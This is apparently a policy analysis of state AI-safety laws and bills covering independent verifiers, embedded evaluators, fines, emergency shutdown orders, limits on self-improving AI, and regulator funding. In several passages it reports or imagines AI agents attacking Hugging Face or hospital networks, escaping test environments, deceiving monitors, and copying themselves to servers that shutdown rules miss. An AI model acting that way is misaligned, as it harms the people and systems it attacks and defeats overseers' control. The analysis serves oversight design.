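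Strict experience requirements would leave almost nobody eligible. In 2025, TechNet, the Chamber and two other business groups opposed AB 1405, describing the field of AI auditing as "virtually non-existent" and arguing that auditors needed professional standards, certification and consequences for misconduct. A year later, the Business Software Alliance called SB 813 premature because California had not yet decided which AI uses needed an audit. If the state acted on both objections, it would not require audits until there were qualified auditors, and would not start qualifying auditors until it required audits. One has to come first, and starting with a voluntary system carries little risk. The agency can begin with modest criteria and tighten them as the field grows, since the act requires it to revise them regularly.

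A laboratory designated as an independent verification organization still needs developers to hire it. SB 813 forbids fees that depend on the result, but a developer that dislikes this year's report can hire a different organization next year. A nonprofit that earns half its income from one developer will be aware of that risk even if the developer never mentions it.

There is good evidence that auditors report less truthfully when the companies they audit choose and pay them, and that a state can reduce this problem. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For some plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund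 and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants then polluted less. The researchers made these changes together, so they could not say how much each contributed. Rechecking would also be harder for AI, because two competent teams may disagree about how dangerous a model is.

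California's laws include none of these measures, although AB 1, the December 2026 bill, would have the state assign evaluators to developers. In a June 2026 policy framework, Anthropic proposed government or pooled funding for evaluators. Either would help an evaluator more than another conflict-of-interest rule, because the evaluator could then lose a client without losing its income.

The laboratory next needs access to the model, but California gives it no legal right to access. Its contract with the developer will determine whether it can test an unreleased model with the safeguards switched off or only the public product. The difference matters because safeguards may block detailed answers about pathogens that the model could otherwise give. Illinois does better by giving its auditors access to all materials reasonably necessary for their work. A federal discussion draft of June 2026,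 from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would have entitled verifiers to unredacted documents and staff interviews.

A verifier can become dependent even on a cooperative developer. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, it used about $400,000 worth of computing services that OpenAI provided free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The agency will have to decide whether a gift like this is the "operational dependence" that SB 813 directs it to look for. Banning such gifts would be a mistake, since nobody can test a company's models without using them, but verifiers should at least disclose the gifts. METR also did the work with a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack, and verifiers should consider whether an investigating model might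 share the faults of the one under investigation.

SB 813 leaves each verifier to propose its own benchmarks for what counts as a pass, so one may propose easier benchmarks than a rival. The agency's working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, will help identify suitable standards, but verifiers don't have to adopt a common one. TechNet warned in July that similar schemes in Ohio and Connecticut could leave companies with conflicting sets of best practices. That would be a serious burden if the schemes were compulsory, but California's is voluntary, and the agency must try to match existing audit standards and accept reports that companies prepared for similar requirements elsewhere.

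The agency's criteria also refer to a model "in operation." The phrase fits a released chatbot better than a model still in training or one that only the developer's staff can use, yet some of the most serious incidents of 2026 involved unreleased models. The agency could interpret the phrase to include internal use, and it should state this in the criteria.

If the laboratory finds that an amateur could get around the model's safeguards in a day, it gives its report to the developer, and the law requires nothing more. If the work also counts as an AB 1405 audit, the report must describe each deficiency and any gaps in the auditor's access, but only the developer has to receive it. The verifier's annual report to the agency and the legislature covers its methods and any changes in its funding or governance. It need not include any findings, and the verifier can redact it to protect trade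 secrets or security. In Illinois, by contrast, the attorney general can read the audit report and the developer must publish a summary.

A California developer can publish a good audit report and withhold a bad one. If it also told the public that its safeguards worked, it would risk violating SB 53, which bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But the attorney general would have to learn about the withheld report before acting on it. AB 1405 protects an auditor's employees who report the auditor's misconduct but gives them no similar protection for reporting what they found at a client.

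Secrecy also weakens the state's control over verifiers. If a verifier approved every model it examined, the agency would have no routine way to notice. With a short confidential summary of every finding, officials could compare verifiers and spot one that never fails a model. Developers already give the Office of Emergency Services confidential risk summaries, which weakens their likely objection that the state might leak their secrets.

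### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Two developers let outside evaluators into their laboratories in the autumn of 2026 without waiting for a law to require it. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff members access much like that of its own employees. A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

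| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI | Verifier under SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's, for six people | Within a scope agreed with each assessor | Whatever the developer agrees to |
| Right to publish | Yes | Yes | Left to the contract |
| What the company can do | Require narrow redactions, but not veto a report | Redact confidential information and request delays | Left to the contract |

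METR appears to have a stronger position at Anthropic, where it has an employee's access, than at OpenAI, where it works within an agreed scope. If METR staff were studying a model's hacking skills and noticed that it had misled its monitors, they could presumably investigate immediately at Anthropic but might have to ask for a wider scope at OpenAI. However, Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI uses four organizations with different methods, which makes it less likely that all of them will miss the same problem.

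Neither company can suppress a report outright, but both can affect what the public reads, and OpenAI can also affect when they read it. A request for a delay is easy to justify while a security hole remains open. But if an assessor agreed to wait until after a model's release, the public would learn of any danger too late to avoid it. Anthropic's June framework includes a useful safeguard against excessive redaction. Evaluators would say publicly whether they thought the company's redactions to its risk report were appropriate, without revealing what it had removed.

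Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Their access is similar, but METR has less authority because it can only publish. A bank also can't dismiss its examiners, while no law obliges Anthropic to continue the arrangement if METR's reports become embarrassing. Compulsory embedding, the first change Newsom asked about, would remove the threat of dismissal, provided the developer couldn't replace a critical verifier with a friendlier one.

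It would also need far more people. METR already works inside both companies and has investigated one of OpenAI's incidents. This lets its staff compare practices at two leading developers, which few outsiders can do. But if California came to rely on METR and then found a serious conflict of interest there, it might hesitate to withdraw the designation, since developers would have few alternatives. Accounting has had this problem since Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, leaving most of the world's largest companies with only four big audit firms to choose from.

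## Fines, advance approval and emergency shutdown orders

The California, New York and Illinois laws let a state punish a developer after it breaks a rule. They don't let any official hold back a model that looks dangerous, or switch off one that is causing harm. A 2026 California ballot measure would have created a commission able to delay new models. Two California bills introduced that December would let the state suspend a model in an emergency and limit how companies use AI to build more powerful AI.

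### Fines under the current laws

The attorney general brings the lawsuits in each of the three states. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* makes a large developer liable only if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its safety framework, fails to report an incident, or doesn't follow its own framework. California's grounds are nearly the same. A developer that follows a weak framework and reports honestly breaks none of these rules, even if its model is very dangerous.

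The fines are small for companies of this size. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue of more than $500 million. In New York, the maximum rises to $3 million after the first violation. If a developer skipped all four of its quarterly risk summaries and a court counted each one separately, it could owe $10 million in New York and $4 million in California.

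The table compares these maximums with those in three proposals that never became law or haven't yet.

| Law or proposal | Maximum fine | What it punishes |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | $1 million per violation | Missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents, breaches of the company's own framework |
| RAISE Act, New York | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Nearly the same |
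| SB 1047, California (vetoed) | 10 percent of the cost of training computing, then 30 percent | Violations that cause harm or imminently threaten public safety |
| Initiative 25-0034, California (not enacted) | 20 percent of California revenue during the violation | Defying an order to delay or stop |
| SB 27, California (introduced) | $1 million or a share of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, per day | Any violation |

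California's SB 1047 based fines on the cost of the computing power used to train a model, calculated at average cloud prices. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximum fine was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. The bill covered cheaper models only if they were made by fine-tuning, so most developers it covered would have faced maximums at least that high. The calculation left out salaries, data and failed experiments, which can cost a laboratory more than the final training run.

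SB 1047's fines were larger but harder to impose, because they would have applied only if a violation caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or imminently threatened public safety. A company that merely skipped a report would have owed nothing, while SB 53 allows a $1 million fine. SB 1047 would also have let the attorney general ask a judge for an injunction, such as an order to withdraw a model. The bill required developers to be able to shut their models down, but no official could have ordered a shutdown without going to court.

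Raising the fines is a good remedy for false statements and hidden incidents. It could backfire for breaches of a safety framework, because companies would have even more reason to keep their commitments vague. Higher fines would work better alongside standards that the state sets itself.

Attorney General Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack presumably doesn't depend on a failure to report it under SB 53, because the state considers the attack below that law's reporting threshold. Like any suit for damages or penalties, it could only be filed after the break-in.

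### A commission that could delay new models

California voters can pass a law directly if enough of them first sign a petition to put it on the ballot. Alexander Oldham's *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (2026), initiative 25-0034, would have created a California AI Safety Commission and required developers to notify it before making their systems substantially more powerful.

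The commission would have been much more independent than the vetoed Board of Frontier Models. The governor would have appointed three of its seven members, the attorney general two, and each house of the legislature one. Members would have served staggered six-year terms, and nobody could have removed them without cause. For five years after leaving, they couldn't have worked for a company the commission regulated.

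The draft had some odd gaps. It disqualified anyone with more than $250,000 invested in a single frontier company and allowed holdings under $50,000 if the member disclosed them and stayed out of that company's cases. It had no rule for an investment of $100,000. It also listed "bias favoring regulated entities" as a reason to remove a commissioner but didn't mention bias against them.

The commission's main power depended on the term *capability expansion*, meaning an increase in a system's abilities, reach or autonomy that materially raises the risk of harm. The harms included lost jobs, threats to democracy and concentration of power as well as safety and loss of control. The commission would have written detailed criteria by regulation. Until it did, any of these would have counted:

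- training or deploying a system with more than 10^26 operations, or with 50 percent more than the company's most capable earlier system, whichever was lower
- improving by 20 percent on one of four named benchmarks, which test general knowledge, mathematics and programming
- adding more than five million California users in six months
- entering a sensitive field, such as medical diagnosis or law enforcement, for the first time
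- letting a system run for more than 24 hours without a human check
- enabling a system to modify, copy or improve itself
- removing or weakening safety measures

The computing test would have been strict. A company whose best system used 4 × 10^25 operations would have had to give notice before training one with more than 6 × 10^25. A company that had already passed 10^26 would have had to give notice for every later system above that figure, even one smaller than its last. The benchmark test was out of date before anyone could have applied it. A model that scores 90 percent can't improve by 20 percent, and leading models already scored about that or better on these benchmarks, so the test would mostly have applied to companies that were behind.

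A company that the commission had certified could go ahead 14 days after giving a short notice, unless the commission found an emergency. Any other company had to wait 45 days. To be certified, a company needed a plan to prevent or compensate for each kind of harm, with practices as good as those that at least one comparable company had already adopted.

If an uncertified company had filed its notice on March 1, 2027, the commission would have had until April 15 to object. It would have had to show the company a draft of its assessment by March 31 to allow the required 15 days for a reply. If the commission had missed its deadline, the company could have proceeded. A delay order could have lasted up to 180 days, until mid-October, or ended sooner if the company fixed the problem.

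The commission could order that delay only if it found that the company's plan was inadequate and created a material risk. It also had to identify a certified company that did better and conclude that the delay was necessary to stop the weaker company from getting ahead of it. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *All Initiatives*, a neutral summary of the measure's effects, describes this as a power to delay "in limited circumstances". The commission could have required advance approval for expansions it classed as high-risk, but most of the system required only advance notice.

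Comparing companies is a sensible idea. A developer that spends months on safety tests may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a delay order would have removed the second developer's advantage. The commission also wouldn't have had to invent safety standards, since it could only demand what some company had shown to be feasible.

But the comparison fails when every company has the same weakness. The measure expressly barred the commission from delaying the whole industry, so if no developer knew how to stop its models from deceiving their monitors, the commission could not have delayed any of them for that reason. It would have been most useful for bringing careless companies up to the level of careful ones. Requiring each developer to show that its own model was safe enough would also cover dangers that no company had solved, but officials would then have to decide what "safe enough"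 means, perhaps within 45 days.

The fines for companies had a similar gap because they depended on revenue in California. If a company with $240 million in annual revenue there had defied a delay order for 90 days, it would have taken in about $59 million in the state during that time and faced a maximum fine of about $12 million. A laboratory with no revenue would have owed nothing. But executives who knowingly allowed a violation could have owed $1 million each, and willfully defying an emergency order in a way that created a substantial risk of catastrophe would have been a felony punishable by two to six years in prison.

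The Attorney General of California published *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (2026) on February 4. It is the official title and summary that a measure needs before its supporters can collect signatures. The measure did not become law, and the commission doesn't exist. Two weeks after the November 2026 election, the governor's office was still presenting emergency shutdown authority as a new idea for the state.

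### The state's November 2026 report

That idea appeared in *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which California's Government Operations Agency wrote in response to Governor Newsom's September executive order. According to the governor, the report recommends that the state set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, instead of letting each choose its own, and that companies undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment.

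The report also recommends that developers prepare verified protocols for containing and shutting down their models, and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Its most ambitious proposal would let the state see how far companies had automated their research, and cap the development and use of self-improving AI. In *recursive self-improvement*, an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The successor could then design a better one, and so on, possibly faster than people could test the results.

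These recommendations go well beyond anything California had considered. Jackson (2025), in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'*, noted at the time that the experts' report of June 2025, on which legislators based SB 53, did not mention a kill switch. Newsom had vetoed even SB 1047, which left shutdown orders to the courts. His office attributes the change to the dozens of incidents in 2026 in which models escaped their test environments. That seems a fair reason, because people who worried about such escapes in 2024 had few real examples.

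A report can't give an agency new powers, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Legislators introduced bills before Becerra took office.

### AB 1 and its state-assigned evaluators

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would rewrite SB 53 and add much of what the report recommends. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who supports the bill, it would cover more models by lowering the computing threshold to 10^25 operations, a tenth of the current figure (Mowshowitz 2026, *RTFB*). At a chip rental price of $2 an hour, training such a model might cost about $14 million, which many companies can afford. But the heaviest duties would apply only to developers that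 spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research.

Developers would have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally and before releasing them. Mowshowitz adds that the bill treats recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk in itself. The assessment before internal use matters most for that risk, because a company could automate its research with a model it never releases.

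AB 1 would also give developers 24 hours to report an incident to the government, instead of the current 15 days, and one hour to alert an authority if lives were at imminent risk, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. A company can't explain much in an hour, but it can tell officials which model is involved and whether it is still running.

The state would assign evaluators to work inside the large developers. Unlike the evaluators now at Anthropic and OpenAI, they wouldn't need the company's consent. They would also make emergency orders more practical, since officials would have someone on site who understood the model and didn't work for its developer.

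The objections are mostly about secrecy and law. Evaluators would see unreleased models and research plans worth billions of dollars, and one who later joined a competitor could do a lot of damage. Staff might also speak less freely to someone who could report them to the state. A developer could argue that a state-assigned evaluator's access amounts to a warrantless government search. Courts allow warrantless inspections in closely regulated industries, but in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) the US Supreme Court noted that it had recognized only four such industries, including mining and gun sales. Clear limits on what evaluators may examine and whom they may tell would help with all of these problems.

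### A shutdown order from alarm to appeal

AB 1 would let the Office of Emergency Services issue emergency orders, including orders to suspend a model's training, use or release. Oldham's initiative set out a detailed procedure for such orders. Together, AB 1's reporting deadlines and the initiative's procedure give a good idea of how a shutdown might work.

If a developer discovered at 9 a.m. on Monday, June 7, 2027, that its research agents had broken out of a test and were attacking hospital networks, it would have until 10 a.m. to alert an authority because patients could die.

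Officials then need evidence, because an outage at one hospital doesn't prove that a model caused it, and the company may not know how many agents are running. Unlike SB 53, AB 1 would let officials order a company to disclose information about an incident, so they could demand the agents' logs first and decide on a suspension a few hours later. An embedded evaluator could tell them whether the logs were complete.

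The decision requires a legal standard. Oldham's commission would have needed substantial evidence of a clear and present danger of catastrophic harm, an imminent loss of human control, or active circumvention of required safety controls. Its interim definition of catastrophic harm started at ten deaths, a hundred people in hospital, or a day's loss of essential services for more than 100,000 Californians. An attack on several hospitals might well meet that definition. The standard of proof has to be lower than certainty, because an official who waits for proof of ten deaths will act too late to prevent them.

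AB 1 gives the decision to the Office of Emergency Services, whose director, like New York's superintendent, could act without waiting for a board to meet. But the governor can fire the director at will, so a governor could use the threat of an order to pressure a company. Requiring written reasons and a quick review by a judge would make that harder.

The state must next notify whoever can carry out the order. Oldham would have required each company to keep an agent in California to accept legal papers. That is enough for a lawsuit, but an emergency order must also reach an engineer who can stop the model, even at 2 a.m. The order may also have to go to cloud companies, since they often offer a developer's models to their own customers.

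SB 1047 defined a *full shutdown* as ending a model's training and the operation of the model and all its modified copies under the developer's control. In this case, the company's engineers would have to end the agents' tasks, cancel the passwords and access keys the agents were using, and make sure that no automatic system restarted the agents. The company should keep the model's weights and logs because investigators will need them. A developer that has never practiced a shutdown could easily miss a step, so verified shutdown protocols are one of the report's most useful recommendations. KTVU reported that a separate package of Senate bills would also require emergency shutdown plans.

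If the state issued its order at 5 p.m. on Tuesday and the company immediately went to court, the initiative would have entitled the company to a first hearing by 5 p.m. on Friday. The order would have expired after 14 days unless the commission held its own hearing and justified an extension of up to 60 days.

A company would probably argue that the state had to give it a hearing before shutting down its business. It would probably lose if the danger was real. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining and Reclamation Association* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let federal officials halt mining that threatened public safety without first holding a hearing, since the owner could get a prompt review afterward. The judge would have more trouble deciding whether the model was that dangerous. Few judges could evaluate the model's logs themselves, and one who wasn't sure might pause the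 order while experts argued.

### What a shutdown order can't reach

Once a company publishes a model's weights, an order to the company can't recall the copies that other people have downloaded. For this reason, the initiative excluded openly released models from most of its rules, but it treated releasing the weights as a capability expansion that a company had to assess first. Assessing the risk before release is the right approach, because a state can't do anything about such a model afterward.

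An escaped copy raises the same problem, even though nobody chose to publish it. If an agent copied the model to a rented server, the developer might not know where it was, but the server's owner could still turn it off. SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the machines of any customer using enough computing to train a covered model. But its definition of a cluster started at 10^20 operations a second, or roughly 100,000 high-end chips. Running a copy takes far fewer chips than training the model did, so a copy could run in a data center too small for the rule to cover. Getting cloud companies of every size to respond to emergency requests might do more good than adding another duty for developers.

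Many of those computers will be outside California. The state can give orders to a company with offices in San Francisco even if its chips are in Texas, but the company could argue that California was regulating business in another state. Oldham tried to avoid that challenge by letting companies meet their obligations with measures for California users alone. That would work for some harms, but it would be nearly useless against a model that attacks hospitals, because an agent serving a customer in Ohio can attack a hospital in Fresno just as easily. The initiative also allowed orders about outside activity that directly affected Californians, but lawyers could have argued for months about which provision took precedence.

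Stopping a model can also hurt people who depend on it, such as patients at a hospital that might use the same model to sort test results. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, but it left that judgment to them. A state agency would need to know which essential services used a model before switching it off. In many cases the agency could order something narrower, such as stopping the agents while leaving the chatbot running, or moving customers to an older version.

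A mistaken order that shut down a model for 14 days would cost a company earning $2 billion a year from that model about $77 million, or 77 times the largest fine under SB 53. The company would lose this money without any court having found that it did anything wrong, which is a good reason for short time limits and fast appeals.

It's a weaker argument against having the power at all, because the same loss of revenue gives a company a reason to keep a doubtful model running, especially if its competitors wouldn't stop theirs. Most developers would probably shut down a model without an order if it was attacking hospitals. An order would still help a willing company, since customers would find it hard to sue over a service that the state had forbidden. The power matters most in the rare case where the company hesitates, and fines that arrive two years later are no substitute for a shutdown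 order.

### SB 27 and limits on self-improving AI

State Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would slow the whole process of building more powerful models, whereas an emergency order responds to something that has already gone wrong. The details come mainly from *Analyzing SB 27* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, the Secure AI Project, but also criticize the bill at length.

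The bill's main limits would apply to very large developers, those that have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations and spent over $1 billion on frontier research in the past 12 months. From April 1, 2027, such a company could use only a certain percentage of its computing power for frontier research and development, including training, experiments and AI agents that do research.

The bill doesn't yet give the percentage. If it were 40 percent, a company with 60,000 chips doing research and 40,000 serving customers would be over the limit. It could move 20,000 chips from research to customers, or keep all 60,000 on research and buy 50,000 more for customers. The second option would lower research's share to 40 percent without slowing the research. Such a cap therefore favors companies with many customers over those that mostly do research. Mowshowitz reports that an OpenAI employee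 known as Roon, who likes AB 1, has doubts about SB 27 partly because of these proportional caps.

The second limit is a waiting period between a company's last change to a model's weights and its use of that model to automate its own research. During the wait, the company could still test the model, train it further, sell access to it and use it for safety and security work. With a three-month wait, a model finished on June 1 could go to customers immediately but couldn't help build its successor until September 1. If each model took three months to build and depended on the last, the wait would double the time between generations to six months.

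The waiting period targets recursive self-improvement more precisely than the computing cap does. It would slow the loop in which each model builds the next, but would do little to delay products that people want. It would also give testers time to find out whether a model was deceptive before it started designing others. Lifland and colleagues expect the waiting period to matter most once companies have fully automated their research, and think the computing cap would have a stronger effect right away.

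According to the same analysis, both limits have a serious loophole because they exempt models trained with 10^25 operations or fewer. Training methods improve so quickly that a new model below the threshold may be better at research than a larger one that has finished its waiting period. Companies could switch their researchers to the smaller model. They could also let startups do the research, since customers could use a new model for AI research while its developer was still barred from doing so.

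Enforcement would depend heavily on the companies' own figures. Very large developers would publish monthly reports on how they divided their computing among research, customers and risk reduction, but Lifland and colleagues note that independent verification wouldn't start until October 2028, 18 months after the cap. Developers could also choose how to count operations, so a company with several kinds of chips could assign its research to whichever chips made the total look smallest. AB 1's evaluators could check the figures much sooner if both bills passed and the state gave them that task.

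The bill would fine companies a share of their worldwide revenue for each day of a violation, but it leaves the percentage blank. At 0.1 percent, a company with $20 billion in annual revenue could owe $20 million a day, or $600 million for a 30-day month. From July 2027, the Office of Emergency Services could also set other limits on the pace of AI progress and require a minimum amount of computing for safety.

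The case for SB 27 depends on how soon self-improving AI might arrive. One member of Lifland's group sees about a 50% chance that AI will surpass the best human AI researchers by May 2027, and the others expect it later that year. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project wrote in a post quoted by Newsweek that full recursive self-improvement could begin in 2027, though with "great uncertainty". These forecasters already want AI to slow down, and their forecasts could easily be wrong by years. If they are right, a legislature that waited for proof would be acting after the process had started.

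The case against the bill is that it would slow useful research along with the dangerous kind, and only at companies that California can reach. A foreign laboratory could use the time to catch up. Under a rule that covers all the large American developers, though, no company would have to slow down while its domestic rivals sped ahead. Lifland and colleagues hope for a delay of about a year at best, mainly to allow time for national and international agreements. Without those agreements, foreign competition would be a strong objection to a long delay, but a weaker one to a delay of a few months.

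Some people inside the laboratories want the bills to pass. Mowshowitz cites two who were speaking for themselves, Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI researcher who supports both bills, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who hopes Google will support them. Mowshowitz writes that a year earlier he wouldn't have endorsed a bill like SB 27 because he feared officials would apply it badly or too aggressively, but that he now considers the risk worth taking. Another bill, SB 11, would go further and impose an outright moratorium.

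SB 27's start date may be its first practical problem. The legislative session begins in earnest on January 4, 2027, as White reported, which leaves less than three months before the cap is due to apply. California laws normally take effect the January after they pass, so an April start would require an urgency clause and a two-thirds vote in each house.

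## Staff, money and technical expertise

The California bills of December 2026 would let the Office of Emergency Services suspend AI models and limit the pace of AI progress. The governor's 2026–27 budget requested two positions and $618,000 a year for the office's current job of receiving reports under SB 53, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). Checking what developers report would take more people, including some whom governments find hard to hire.

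### What the work requires

Suppose a developer states in its quarterly summary that a new internal model can't give serious help with biological weapons because it failed most of a test on laboratory problems. To judge that claim, a board needs an engineer who has run such tests and a biologist who can tell whether the questions were hard enough.

If five developers each filed four summaries a year, and each summary took a week to study, the reading would take 20 weeks. Two good specialists could do that, but they could not also check whether the summaries were accurate, which would require getting the full assessments and repeating some of the tests. One outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of computing, nearly two-thirds of the emergency office's annual funding for SB 53.

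In the budget request, the office's two positions are for setting up the channels for incident reports and confidential summaries. The request doesn't mention testing or analysis. California's Department of Justice, which the attorney general heads, asked for eight positions and $2.2 million in the first year. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025) lists the staff the department wanted as attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries, with money for outside consultants. A Senate subcommittee approved both requests by 2 votes to 1 in May 2026, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee.

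The Department of Justice first estimated its needs when an earlier version of SB 53 sent incident reports to the attorney general. Legislators moved that work to the emergency office so late that the bill's cost analysis left out the office's expenses. The department still asked for eight positions, which is not excessive because lawsuits against large AI companies can occupy several lawyers for years. But two positions are too few for the emergency office, which has to understand the reports.

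Both states also have to keep secrets. A summary of what an unreleased model can do would interest competitors and foreign intelligence services. The New York State Senate's bill requires DIGIT to take "all reasonable precautions" to restrict these summaries to authorized staff. That probably means background checks, encrypted storage and a record of everyone who opens a file.

California's emergency office already oversees the state's cybersecurity center, which should help, but the office's record with technology is mixed. It expected to finish a digital 911 system by 2022. It has spent $456.6 million since 2019 and, after reports of lost and misrouted calls, now aims to finish in 2030. A reporting portal for a few companies is a much simpler project, but the state should still have outside experts try to break into it before developers send anything sensitive.

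### Who pays

California requested the money for SB 53 from its General Fund, which consists mostly of tax revenue. Developers can't influence the office funded this way by disputing a fee, but the office has to compete with schools and prisons for money, and legislators can cut its funding in a bad budget year.

Penalties are an even less reliable source of funding. The Department of Justice plans to enforce another AI law, AB 853, with money from a fund that receives penalties from consumer protection cases. The state borrowed $280 million from that fund over two years, and the Senate committee expected the fund's balance to fall from $216 million to $1.9 million by the end of 2026–27. An agency that depends on penalties also has a reason to pursue the most profitable violations instead of the most dangerous ones.

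The February and June 2024 drafts of California's SB 1047 would have let the Frontier Model Division charge developers fees. Under an early version of the bill, the fees would have gone into the Division's own fund, but the Division could have spent only what the legislature appropriated. Under California's constitution, a regulatory fee that exceeds the reasonable cost of the regulation generally counts as a tax, which needs a two-thirds vote in each house.

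New York charges large frontier developers "in pro rata shares" for all the direct and indirect costs of administering the RAISE Act. A developer can't lawfully operate a frontier model in the state without paying its share. If it pays late, DIGIT can hold a hearing and impose a penalty equal to the amount owed.

The act doesn't specify what the shares should be proportional to. The table shows two possibilities, assuming DIGIT costs $6 million a year and five developers must pay. The budget, the number of developers and their revenues are all invented.

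| Developer | Annual revenue | Equal shares | Shares based on revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $40 billion | $1.2 million | $3.2 million |
| B | $20 billion | $1.2 million | $1.6 million |
| C | $10 billion | $1.2 million | $800,000 |
| D | $4 billion | $1.2 million | $320,000 |
| E | $1 billion | $1.2 million | $80,000 |

Equal shares would cost Developer E 0.12 percent of its revenue and Developer A 0.003 percent. Shares based on revenue are fairer to the smaller companies, but Google could object that most of its revenue comes from advertising. Charging by the number of frontier models would match DIGIT's workload more closely, but it would give developers a reason to describe a new model as an update to an old one.

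DIGIT wouldn't lose money if Developer A left New York, because the other developers would have to cover its share. Developer B's bill would rise from $1.6 million to about $3.4 million under the revenue formula. Companies would accept such changes more readily if they knew the formula in advance.

California's 911 surcharge is a good model. The state divides the authorized spending by the number of eligible phone lines, and the law caps the charge at 80 cents per line per month. The RAISE Act has neither a formula nor a cap, but DIGIT could adopt a formula by regulation before it sends the first bills.

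### Industry money and independence

Charging developers a legally required fee is much safer than letting them choose and pay their own auditors, because a dissatisfied company can't take its money elsewhere. The US Office of Thrift Supervision lacked that protection because it relied on fees from savings banks, which could move to another regulator by changing their charters. Washington Mutual's fees made up more than a tenth of the agency's budget, and a Senate investigation found that the agency had been too deferential to the bank before it failed in 2008. Congress voted to abolish the agency in 2010.

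The danger is smaller in New York, because a developer can't escape DIGIT without giving up its business in the state. Some danger remains, since Developer A in the illustration pays more than half the budget and would probably expect access to officials. Companies that pay for every new inspector also have a reason to lobby the legislature to keep the office small.

General Fund money doesn't remove that pressure, because the same companies can lobby the politicians who write the budget. Legislators also have to take money from something else whenever the office needs to grow. A charge on developers therefore seems better, as long as developers have no say over the total and the office doesn't keep any fines.

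### What larger bodies cost

The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) estimated that the proposed California AI Safety Commission would have cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year. The estimate included commissioners, technical experts, investigations and extra work for the Department of Justice and the courts. The office warned that the cost would depend on unknowns such as how many companies the measure covered and how the commission used its authority.

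Companies would have paid a registration fee and then an annual assessment of up to 0.5 percent of their California revenue. At the maximum rate, raising $30 million would have required $6 billion in combined California revenue. Some assessments would have been based on research spending in the state instead, which would have helped raise money from laboratories with few sales.

The commission could also have borrowed up to $10 million from the General Fund, since a new body needs staff before it can work out whom to bill. It would have had to repay the loan with interest within three years of the first annual assessments. Putting the commission's fines into its own fund was a weaker part of the plan.

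The table sets these sums beside those for two national bodies that test AI models.

| Body | Money | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| California Office of Emergency Services, SB 53 work | $618,000 a year, requested | 2 positions |
| California Department of Justice, SB 53 work | $2.2 million in the first year, requested | 8 positions |
| California AI Safety Commission, never created | Tens of millions of dollars a year, estimated | No estimate |
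| Center for AI Standards and Innovation, US | $300 million over three years, in a draft bill | Not specified in news of the draft |
| AI Security Institute, UK | £100 million for its predecessor in 2023 | More than 100 technical staff by 2025 |

New York doesn't appear to have published a budget or staffing target for DIGIT. PEF's *Department of Financial Services* (2025), a public employees' union's summary of that year's budget proposal, lists 1,441 staff and $471 million for DIGIT's parent department. The department expected 194 people, about one in seven, to leave within a year. At that rate, a team of eight AI specialists would lose about one person a year.

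A June 2026 discussion draft would provide the federal center with an average of $100 million a year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). That is about 35 times what California requested for its two SB 53 offices combined. Congress allowed the center's predecessor up to $10 million in 2024.

The gap exists partly because the national bodies run their own tests on advanced models, while California's offices collect reports and bring lawsuits. It would be wasteful for every state to build a testing institute, but a state needs at least a few people who can tell whether someone else's test was done well, even if private verifiers do most of the testing.

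### Recruiting against the laboratories

The emergency office's request comes to $309,000 per position, which has to cover benefits, equipment and other costs as well as salary. In 2025, leading laboratories commonly advertised base salaries above $300,000 for research engineers, plus shares. *New York financial regulator seeks digital currency AI expert for policy unit*, a report from about 2024 on the trade site CoinGeek, gives the pay for a policy job at DIGIT's parent department as $84,156 to $106,454. An engineer there would presumably earn more, but not three times as much.

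Pay isn't the deciding factor for every researcher. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, became the UK institute's chief scientist. Paul Christiano, who once led a safety team at OpenAI, joined the US institute in 2024 as its head of AI safety. Both institutes could let staff test unreleased models, while the current state laws mostly let staff read summaries. Giving state staff real access to models might attract more good researchers than a modest raise would.

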